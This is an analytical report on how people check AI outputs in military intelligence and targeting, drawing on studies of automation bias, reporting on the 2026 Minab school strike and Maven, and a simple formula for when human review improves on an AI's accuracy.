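The studies most relevant to checking disagree about whether using AI weakens people's own skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes two of them. In one, people judged claims over several weeks. They did better with AI, but their accuracy on new items right after using it declined from week to week. In the other, by Karny and colleagues, people became neither better nor worse at the task after AI help. The effect also depends on the form of the help. In high-school mathematics, unrestricted AI use lowered students' later unaided scores, while a tutor that guided them through the work largely avoided this harm.

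None of these studies tested ISR personnel, whose situation differs in ways that could make the problem worse. Doctors still watch the whole video when AI is on, but an imagery analyst may see only flagged tiles. Doctors can learn from laboratory tests whether the tissue they removed was an adenoma, while analysts seldom learn what was under camouflage netting. Launchers are also rarer than adenomas, and an enemy changes its camouflage. The Polish doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, whereas many of Maven's newer users may never acquire the skill in the first place.

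### Judging before seeing the AI output

People can keep practising during normal work by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First? (2022)*, 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the AI's flags immediately. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the flags and could change their minds.

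Those who judged first agreed with 65% of the AI's flags, compared with 71% in the other group. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who judged first were right more often than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are small and uncertain. Taken at face value, they mean that judging first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, because the four-point gain when it is wrong is twice the two-point loss when it is right.

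The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes the same step for accountants, but leaves open whether recording an estimate reduces harmful reliance or makes people stick to a wrong answer.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether 70 doctors did better on written cases when they saw a language model's answer before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better. Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the other group, but this difference could also be due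 to chance. Among participants who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was statistically significant.

The transcripts also suggested that the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent, was drifting towards the answers that doctors had pasted in. An ISR unit should therefore run the model before giving it the analyst's judgement, and hide the output from the analyst until she has recorded that judgement.

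The method can fail under time pressure. In the medical emergencies simulated for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a correct recommendation came too late in 103 of 306 decisions because the participant had already answered and moved on. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made pathology experts give more weight to AI advice, even though they had made their own estimates first.

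Cognitive forcing steps make people think before they accept advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that these steps reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do, but that three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The most effective versions also tend to annoy users, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

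For these reasons, analysts shouldn't have to judge every image before seeing the AI's output, but doing so for some images could still be useful practice. If an analyst reviews 400 boxes in a shift and judges one in ten this way, at an extra 45 seconds each, it adds half an hour to her shift. Some of those images should come from recorded missions with known answers, so that she gets feedback and the unit can see whether her unaided performance is falling. The experiments above didn't test whether this practice preserves skill over months.

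### When the AI is far more accurate

One objection is that unaided practice wastes time where the AI is much better than people. If a detector correctly classifies 99% of aircraft parked on open runways and an analyst correctly classifies 85%, a month of practice won't make her a useful check on it. Once an AI is accurate enough, human corrections do more harm than good. Bainbridge herself wrote that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement is inadequate, the person who has to check them has "an impossible task".

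The objection holds for that runway. An armed force can let some rarely needed skills go, such as navigating by the stars. But the 99% applies to particular conditions. The detector may do far worse at the treeline or against a new decoy, and it may sometimes be unavailable. Suppose 1,000 launchers pass through a unit's area in a year and the detector is down for 20 of them. If practice raises the share that analysts find unaided from 50% to 75%, they find five more of those 20. A commander can weigh those five launchers against the hours of practice.

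More fundamentally, someone has to establish the 99% figure. When the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage, people who can read raw images have to label a new test set. If they learned what a launcher looks like from the detector's boxes, their labels will repeat the detector's mistakes.

Maven's 100,000 users don't all need to become imagery analysts. A smaller group could label the test images, take the difficult cases and keep the full skill by regularly working without AI. An artillery officer who has never read a raw image needs to recognise when he can't check a box the AI has drawn, and to have a quick way to reach someone who can.

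## The case for changing the system and the workload first

People who would change the system and the workload first argue that an armed force has to provide most of what a check needs before an operator can use it. For example, an artillery officer can only call an expert if one is on duty and there is time to wait for an answer. Even a skilled analyst fails if she has no time, no evidence apart from the AI output, no authority to stop what happens next, or no test results for the system she is checking.

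Each shortage blocks a different step of the check. An analyst in a hurry doesn't notice that an output needs scrutiny. If her only evidence comes from the same source as the output, any mistake in that source affects both. Without test results she has to guess how much to doubt the output, and without authority her decision has no effect.

A hypothetical example shows why supporters put these conditions before training. Suppose an analyst has time to examine half of the wrong targets on a list and finds independent evidence for half of those. She recognises the mistake in 60% of the cases where she has evidence, and can then get the target removed 80% of the time. She stops 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 12%, of the wrong targets. A course that raises her recognition rate to 90% would increase the share she stops to 18%. Enough time and evidence for every target would increase it to 48% without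 any training, and to 72% with the course.

### AI in the campaign against Iran

Supporters of this view can now point to the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (Centcom) ran the campaign and used the Maven Smart System to plan it. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI helped staff process large amounts of information while people made the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

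Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. According to the commentary in War on the Rocks, Centcom used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues write in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times report from March, that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference affects what a reviewer has to check. She can compare a ranking of known sites with the commander's priorities, but if the model proposes a new site, someone has to establish what is there.

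Many of the opening targets were probably known sites. Albergotti reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that staff have compiled over decades.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Pentagon data cited in War on the Rocks show 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. The same commentary reports Project Maven's own claim that it has since accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day, but doesn't include the number of people who reviewed them.

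Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review targets in several stages. Albergotti's sources describe another review of each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said that, before the Iran campaign, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They did not say how many people reviewed the targets or how long they spent on each one.

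### Time per target

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the reported totals limit how long a review could last. The staffing figures in this table are invented.

| Targets in 24 hours | One reviewer always on duty | Twenty reviewers always on duty | Twenty people working eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

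Keeping twenty reviewers on duty around the clock takes sixty people working eight-hour shifts, so the figures in the last column are a third of those in the column before it. If several people have to approve each target in turn, each person has even less time.

Fixed targets allow more time than the table shows, because staff can review them before the campaign starts. Spreading the work over 48 hours doubles every figure. But this only helps if planners finalise the target list early enough, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to do so.

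An average time per target also hides the difficult cases. Twenty reviewers on duty for 24 hours provide 480 hours of work. If 200 of the 1,000 target records rest on old imagery, and a proper check of each takes two hours, only 80 hours remain for the other 800, or six minutes each. With 5,000 targets and the same share of old records, the old ones alone would need 2,000 hours. Reviewers can't solve this by working faster or knowing more. A commander has to add reviewers, delay the strikes or accept fewer targets.

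*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports, citing CNN, that before the Iran campaign staff updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed sites largely unverified. The priority is understandable, since a launcher can move overnight, but records of fixed sites can also become outdated when a building's use changes.

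### What is known about Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The school's land was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

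The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, advisers to the defence secretary told Pentagon staff that the report on the strike would wait until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when Newsweek ran O'Connor's (2026) review of the campaign, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Most explanations of the mistake therefore come from anonymous sources.

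| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The site had visibly changed years earlier | Satellite images | Outsiders can check it |
| US forces hit the school because they used outdated data | Officials describing the Pentagon's inquiry | The Pentagon has not published its findings |
| The US failed to do everything feasible to verify the target | UN fact-finding mission | Published conclusion, not binding |
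| Commanders set aside alerts about old records | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN | US officials neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the inquiry | Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault |
| An AI system chose the school or misidentified it | No published evidence | Not established |

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on Maven had contributed. The site was entered into Maven with its old military classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Both accounts can be true, because a ranking program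 can work as designed on a false record while staff wrongly assume that it has checked the record.

Nobody has shown publicly that reviewers without Maven would have caught the mistake. The United States made a very similar mistake in 1999, when an air strike based on old maps hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. At Minab, AI may have made such an assumption easier to make or left less time to question it, but the size of either effect is unknown.

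### Evidence that reaches the reviewer

The best evidence for changing the system first is the case of an analyst who seems to have done the job well. In 2019 this analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed, examined the evidence and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. The tool didn't connect to the database from which the military develops targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the reporting. Better training could not have transferred the correction to that database.

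The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times without updating its record. Maven draws on many data sources, but they offer little protection when the classification on the screen comes from one old record, even if that classification appears many times.

Albergotti also describes a common practice in which reviewers who notice something odd about a target can ask for computer vision to compare satellite images for changes. The comparison would be most useful to reviewers who haven't noticed anything, but they have no reason to ask for it. A better system would run it on every fixed target and show the newest image beside the one used to classify the target, with both dates visible.

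Palantir has since built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. To judge it, a commander also needs to know how many stale records it misses and how many sound ones it flags. If it flagged 100 of 1,000 targets, twenty reviewers on duty for 24 hours could spend almost five hours on each flagged target, but any stale records among the other 900 would not be reviewed.

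Corrections after a strike also need to reach the people planning the next one, because operators can't learn from a mistake if they aren't allowed to read the explanation for it. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that by early July commanders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together, but another source disagreed. Cohen's sources also said that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although strikes were continuing.

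### Authority to stop

CNN's account suggests that a strike can go ahead even when the warning system works. The platform for developing targets carried alerts that some Iranian records needed checking again, according to its sources, and senior commanders approved strikes anyway because they wanted to move quickly. If so, the failure occurred when commanders approved the strikes. To stop one, an analyst who agreed with every alert would have needed the power to hold a target, or quick access to somebody who had it.

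Several reviews that might have put the target on hold were optional. US doctrine includes target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but a commander doesn't have to request it. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. The Pentagon also had teams that worked to reduce civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 strategy that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. The officials who described the investigation were not sure that such a review would have raised doubts about the school.

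When a system only warns that a target record is old, the strike goes ahead unless someone objects. A hold rule would instead block the strike if the record was older than a set age, until a named person had confirmed the target with newer evidence. A commander could still override the hold, but would have to do so openly and give a reason. The age limit would need to vary by target, since a week-old image may be good enough for a runway but useless for a mobile launcher.

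While a reviewer holds a target to look for newer imagery, a real launcher may fire or leave. An armed force that introduces a hold rule should therefore count the valid targets the rule delays as well as the bad ones it stops.

### Testing before deployment

A reviewer also needs to know how often the system is wrong. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to War on the Rocks. These figures date from 2024, so they may not reflect the current system's accuracy, and they don't separate false alarms, misses and wrong labels. A reviewer who knew them in 2024 would still have had reason to treat each Maven identification as a suggestion.

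The Pentagon is now less able to produce newer figures. In May 2025 the defence secretary cut roughly half the staff of the office that independently tests weapons and other systems. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, and the department relies on benchmarks that vendors provide. Operators need results for their own terrain, sensors and tasks, which even an accurate vendor test may not provide.

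Testing the detector alone would not have revealed the problem at Minab, because a model could recognise every building in an image and still leave a school's old military classification in place. The test has to cover the whole process, including the databases, the display and the people, at the pace of a real campaign. For example, a command could plant 20 stale records among 1,000 in an exercise and count how many reach the approved list. If eight did, 40% of such mistakes would be getting through, and the command could use the exercise log to find the stages at which each one was missed.

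### What interface experiments found

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested whether people judge an AI's advice better when they can see the situation for themselves. In each of two experiments, 90 online participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars. Some saw no information about conditions such as dust storms, some saw this information, and others saw it and answered questions about it. Everyone then saw six charts of the AI's proposed landing path, and half of the groups also rated each chart as good, bad or maybe. Participants recorded a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again.

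In the second experiment, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. When it was wrong, people who had information about the conditions were significantly less likely to follow its recommendation (p = 0.0006), although they still followed it roughly 40% of the time. Having to rate the charts of the AI's proposal made no significant difference (p = 0.12), and people who did so tended to report more mental demand and frustration.

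The result supports giving operators independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the order of the screens matters. The comparison group never saw the weather, which determined when the AI failed, so it had little chance of learning the pattern. The task also had no time limit, and participants didn't need military experience.

Newer experiments also show that a display can influence people's effort and decisions. The coloured borders tested by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues influenced effort, and people in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer suggestions when each rejection meant extra work. A targeting display that needs one click to approve a target but a written justification to hold it would probably discourage holds in the same way. Holding should be at least as quick as approving, and operators can write the explanation afterwards.

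### Patriot and Aegis

Two older air-defence systems show how much depends on the organisation around the automation. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system, and Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Both track aircraft and missiles and have modes in which they can fire without a person approving each shot.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report judged the criteria for that classification too broad for the conditions in Iraq. It also found that the soldiers had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace to check the classification against.

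The report also criticised their training, which had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, argued more broadly in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews trusted the automation too readily and that routine drills had not prepared them to supervise it.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre contrasts this with the Navy's approach to Aegis. A ship's captain and crew decide in advance which rules the system will follow and how much it may do by itself, and they practise extensively with those settings. The crew's knowledge is useful partly because the captain can act on it by changing the settings, so training and organisation are hard to separate here.

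The Aegis record also includes a disaster, in which the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. O'Connor recalls that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew misread the data and reported that the plane was descending towards them. Patriot units and Aegis ships also faced different traffic and threats, so comparing their records can't show how much of the difference comes from training.

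### The reply from those who favour training

Supporters of training can also cite evidence from the same campaign. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, though it is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies. A short lesson on what Maven does not check might have corrected the staff's belief. It would also help staff meet their existing duty to understand each AI system they use.

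The new function that flags inconsistencies makes such a lesson more necessary. Staff who once wrongly expected Maven to find stale records now have a reason to expect it, and may check unflagged records less carefully. They need to learn which inconsistencies the function can and can't find.

Rules have the same weakness. Optional vetting helps only if a commander knows when to ask for it, and the alerts that CNN's sources described did not stop the people with authority to act on them. A stricter hold rule would remove some of that discretion, but someone who understands the targets would still have to set the age limits and judge the overrides. This is a strong argument for training commanders, who seldom appear in studies of people checking AI outputs, and a weaker one for giving more lessons to analysts whose warnings commanders already have.

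Training can also start sooner. Replacing a database may take years, but a unit can teach its staff this week that the database and the analysts' notes are not connected. A reviewer who knows this could then search the notes herself, if she has access and enough time.

A command could use the exercise with 20 stale records to find out which change it needs most. One group of reviewers would get a lesson on what Maven does not check, another would see dated images side by side, and a third would get twice as long for each target. A fourth would work as usual. All four would have the same power to hold a target. The command would count the stale records each group stopped and the sound targets it held by mistake. If the lesson worked as well as the extra time, the command could start with the lesson, because it costs less than doubling the number of reviewers.

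## Whether a human check improves on the AI alone

An exercise that counts the bad targets reviewers stop and the sound ones they hold by mistake also helps show whether the command would have done better to accept the AI's outputs unchecked. The answer depends largely on how accurate the AI already is.

### When a check helps

Let a be the share of AI outputs that are right, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and o the chance that she overturns a right one. (Here c is a probability, not the criterion from signal detection theory.) After the check, the right outputs are the ones she left alone, a(1 − o), plus the ones she corrected, (1 − a)c. The accuracy of the team is therefore

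a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c.

This exceeds a only if (1 − a)c is greater than ao, or

c/o > a/(1 − a).

To improve on the AI's accuracy, a reviewer has to correct a larger share of its wrong outputs than the share of right ones she overturns, and the required ratio between those shares rises with the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong outputs and overturns 20% of the right ones has a ratio of 2, so she raises accuracy from 60% to 64%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19, and the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 78%.

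The reviewer in the valley was much better than this. Before the lecture, she removed 40 of 49 false alarms and overturned 1 of 18 real detections. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 14.7. The table shows the effect she would have on other AI systems if both rates stayed the same.

| AI alone | Ratio needed | AI with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 89.3% |
| 80% | 4 | 91.9% |
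| 95% | 19 | 93.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.3% |

She makes the two most accurate systems worse because her criterion suits a less accurate AI. If she kept the same sensitivity but used the best criterion for an AI that is right 95% of the time, she would correct 53% of its wrong outputs and overturn 0.8% of its right ones, raising accuracy to about 97%.

Some reviewers ignore the AI's answer and rely on their own judgement. If such a reviewer is right with probability h, whether or not the AI is right, then c = h and o = 1 − h, and the condition becomes h > a. She helps only if she is more accurate than the AI, and the team is then exactly as accurate as she is. For the team to be more accurate than either of them alone, she has to know which of the AI's outputs to doubt.

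The formula assumes each output has two possible answers, so overturning a wrong one always makes it right. With twenty types of vehicle to choose from, c should count only the changes that end in the right label. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are on a target list. It covers only the outputs she sees, so it leaves out any launcher the AI never flagged.

### Working with a more accurate machine

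Experiments on face matching show that the condition is hard to meet when the machine is very accurate. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 people in the United States whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant judged 40 pairs unaided, then another 40 while seeing the answers of a simulated facial recognition system. The researchers based the system on a real algorithm, added errors so that it was correct on 38 of the 40 pairs, and told participants that it was 95% accurate.

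People were right 82.2% of the time unaided and 91.3% of the time with the system's help, but they would have scored 95% by accepting every answer it gave. According to the formula, they must have overturned between 3.9% and 9.2% of the system's right answers, depending on how many of its errors they corrected. That is 1.5 to 3.5 pairs out of 38, enough to outweigh any corrections they made.

Correcting both of the system's errors would have added only five points, so participants had little room to improve on it. A few did reach 100% with its help. But most seem to have expected to do worse than the system, since 127 of the 160 predicted that they would score below 95% with its help and only 12 predicted a higher score. Participants who said in advance that they trusted the system improved more than those who didn't, though on average they also scored below it. Trust helped because the system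 was much better than they were, and trusting a poor system would have lowered their scores.

Five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock used simulated systems that were more than 90% accurate. In these too, people did better with the system's help but worse than the system alone, because they overturned some of its right answers and missed some of its errors.

A study of numerical estimates suggests one reason. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the percentages of blue and orange in a display. In most trials, they gave an estimate, saw a machine's recommendation, gave a second estimate and then learned the true answer. The recommendations were always within 1.5 percentage points of the truth at first, then strayed by up to 10 points for a while, and finally became accurate again.

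| | Accurate machine | Inaccurate machine | Accurate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of first estimate (points) | 3.06 | 2.91 | 2.75 |
| Average error of recommendation | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0.75 |
| Average error of second estimate | 1.58 | 2.75 | 1.79 |
| Weight given to recommendation | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

A weight of 0 means people kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the recommendation. Most people moved a roughly constant fraction of the way towards the recommendation, however far it was from their own estimate. This simple averaging model fitted 77 of the 89 participants best in at least one of the two accurate phases, and 36 in both.

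When the machine was inaccurate, averaging made people's second estimates slightly better than both their first estimates and the machine's recommendations. When the machine was accurate, averaging halved people's errors but left them twice as large as the machine's. If people's errors are normally distributed and independent of the machine's, the best weight to give the recommendation is about 0.95 for the accurate machine and 0.29 for the inaccurate one. People were therefore close to the ideal with the inaccurate machine but gave the accurate one far too little weight. After the inaccurate phase, they trusted the machine less than before, and their second estimates got worse even though their first estimates had improved.

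An analyst can average her count of vehicles in a depot with the AI's count, but averaging doesn't work for labels such as "launcher" and "log pile". For yes-or-no outputs, the closest equivalent is to follow her own judgement on a fixed share of cases and the AI on the rest. Unless she chooses those cases well, she helps only if she is more accurate than the AI (again, h > a).

### What the meta-analyses found

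*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the largest early attempt to combine experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

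The average includes both gains and losses, in a pattern that fits the formula. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as ISR reviewers do.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments by Cabrera and co-workers that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the 90%, which people could not have reached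 from their own judgement alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a successor by the same team that covers only generative AI. The team used AI agents to find papers and extract their results, and will keep updating the analysis as new studies appear. The version of 26 October 2026 contains 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments but remains statistically significant. The intervals from 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the larger loss doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI.

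Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, which is necessary to show that people improve on it. The rest can show only that AI helps people. The automated method may also have introduced mistakes. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a model from another company found no errors in the figures extracted from 30 papers, but both checks are small.

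*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for teams of people and AI. This may not contradict the results above, because the studies defined effectiveness in different ways. A team that beats a doctor working alone can count as a success even if the AI would have done better without the doctor.

One objection to the poor average result is that most experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and were not shown the correct answers afterwards. Only ten papers included conditions in which people were shown the correct answer after each case.

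Results with this feedback averaged g = 0.12 relative to the better of people or AI alone, and results without it averaged −0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI also explained its outputs, with a gain of 0.30 when people got feedback (the interval included zero) and a clear loss of 0.31 when they didn't. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may account for the pattern. Feedback also wasn't enough in the colour experiment, where people saw the true answer every time and still gave the accurate machine too little weight.

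Results varied greatly between experiments in both meta-analyses, so the averages don't reliably predict results for any particular unit. An ISR unit needs its own figures for a, c and o.

### Comparisons with military analysts

Few public figures compare AI alone with AI checked by people. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a test in which AI narrowed down the data and analysts then examined what it had found. According to O'Callaghan, who described the test, precision was 44% for the AI alone, about 85% for people alone and more than 95% for people who used the AI's results to decide where to look. The work took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes.

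If the figures are right, people and the AI together did better than either alone, and worked much faster than people unaided. But the AI was easy to improve on. At a precision of 44%, more than half of its reports were wrong, so even overturning reports at random would have raised accuracy. The result can't show whether analysts would improve on a detector that is right 95% of the time. Precision also doesn't measure how many objects the AI missed.

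In 2024, evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven was right 60% of the time and analysts 84%. Under the formula, an analyst who was right 84% of the time regardless of the AI's answer would have a c/o ratio of 5.25. That is well above the 1.5 needed to improve on an AI with 60% accuracy, but well below the 19 needed for one with 95% accuracy. The comparison supports human review of that version of Maven, but it doesn't justify the same review for later versions.

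The corps also has a routine that could supply the missing numbers. At a 2024 conference covered by AFCEA, a US association for military communications and intelligence, General Cogbill described people standing over analysts as they respond to the system identifying an object as a tank. Every 90 days, members of the corps test the algorithms and ask whether to change them. If they also recorded how often analysts corrected the system's wrong identifications and overturned its right ones, they could calculate whether the analysts were helping.

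Other military comparisons have tested different abilities. Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* (2020) describes a US Defense Intelligence Agency experiment that drew attention to experts' overconfidence, which matters for checking because an overconfident reviewer is likely to overturn too many correct outputs. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools in a US Air Force experiment planned a complex battle faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. The scenario was outside the usual Air Force training, which may have put the professionals at a disadvantage, and picking the best tool afterwards favours the AI. The result also doesn't rule out that planners could improve the AI's plans.

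There is even less evidence for written intelligence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, most of them on AI for analysing public information and cyber threats, and found that researchers had rarely evaluated these systems with human analysts. It describes oversight of AI agents, which choose their own tools and carry out several steps, as "unvalidated". Only one system had a measured rate of invented facts on this kind of work. Its developers measured 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce.

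The review still recommends leaving verification to analysts. This may be prudent, but the recommendation is based on a lack of evidence that AI is reliable, not on evidence that analysts catch its errors. The review's 74 studies were also hand-picked, and 14 of them are about unrelated subjects such as surgery, so it may have missed studies that tested analysts' oversight.

The value of a depends heavily on the test, as one contrast in the review shows. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the language model GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. When other researchers tested language models on analysts' actual work, such as sorting reports and describing who was behind an attack, none reached a standard that analysts would accept on the harder tasks. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that the choice of test shaped the result. On their own, the exam scores suggest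 that experts should not change the model's answers, so a unit that puts a vendor's exam score into the formula could drop a check it needs.

### Where people add most

People can add most where their mistakes differ from the AI's. Liu and colleagues trained thirteen image classifiers on imperfect human labels and compared the classifiers' mistakes with the labellers'. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when the researchers changed the training labels or the underlying network, while the labellers made different ones. A second AI detector may therefore be a weaker check than a person who is less accurate overall.

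People were also more accurate than the classifiers on images where the classifiers had low confidence. The reverse did not hold, because images that were hard for people were also hard for the classifiers. A person may easily recognise a truck at an angle that confuses a classifier, but both may fail to identify a blurred shape under netting.

Liu and colleagues used these differences in a simple procedure for combining human and machine answers, which beat people alone, AI alone and pairs of AI systems. Research on face recognition has also found large gains from combining independent decisions by people and algorithms. In both cases, the person answers without first seeing the machine's answer. An ISR unit could do the same by having the analyst judge the raw image first, then using a fixed rule, set on earlier images with known answers, to choose between the analyst's answer and the AI's.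 This would keep analysts from moving partway towards every recommendation, but the unit would have to update the rule whenever the detector changed.

Choosing which outputs to inspect can turn a harmful check into a useful one. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are right. It assigns high confidence to 800 of them, and about 792 of those are right. Of the other 200, about 158 are right. An analyst who is right 85% of the time judges each case for herself.

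| Outputs the analyst decides | Right outputs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 950 |
| All | 850 |
| Only the 200 with low confidence | 962 |

The analyst has the same skill in every row. She helps in the last row because she is more accurate than the AI on those 200 cases, which the AI gets right only 79% of the time. But in that row nobody checks the confident outputs, which include eight errors, so a unit would need to inspect some of those outputs as well.

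Information the AI lacks is another good reason to overrule it. An analyst may know that a logging company started work in the valley yesterday, or that a friendly unit has parked its trucks under the trees. Gonzalez and colleagues describe such contextual knowledge as one of the main things people bring to a team with AI. This knowledge can improve accuracy even if it covers few cases. If the analyst overturns outputs only when she has nearly conclusive evidence, she might correct just 20% of the wrong ones and overturn 0.2% of the right ones. Those rates, a ratio of 100 to 1, would raise a 95% accurate AI to 95.8%.

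Dividing the work between people and AI in advance may also help. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI combinations with the better of the two alone. On that measure, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than others (p = 0.031). The result is exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of factors they tested, but it fits the test O'Callaghan described, in which the AI searched and people identified.

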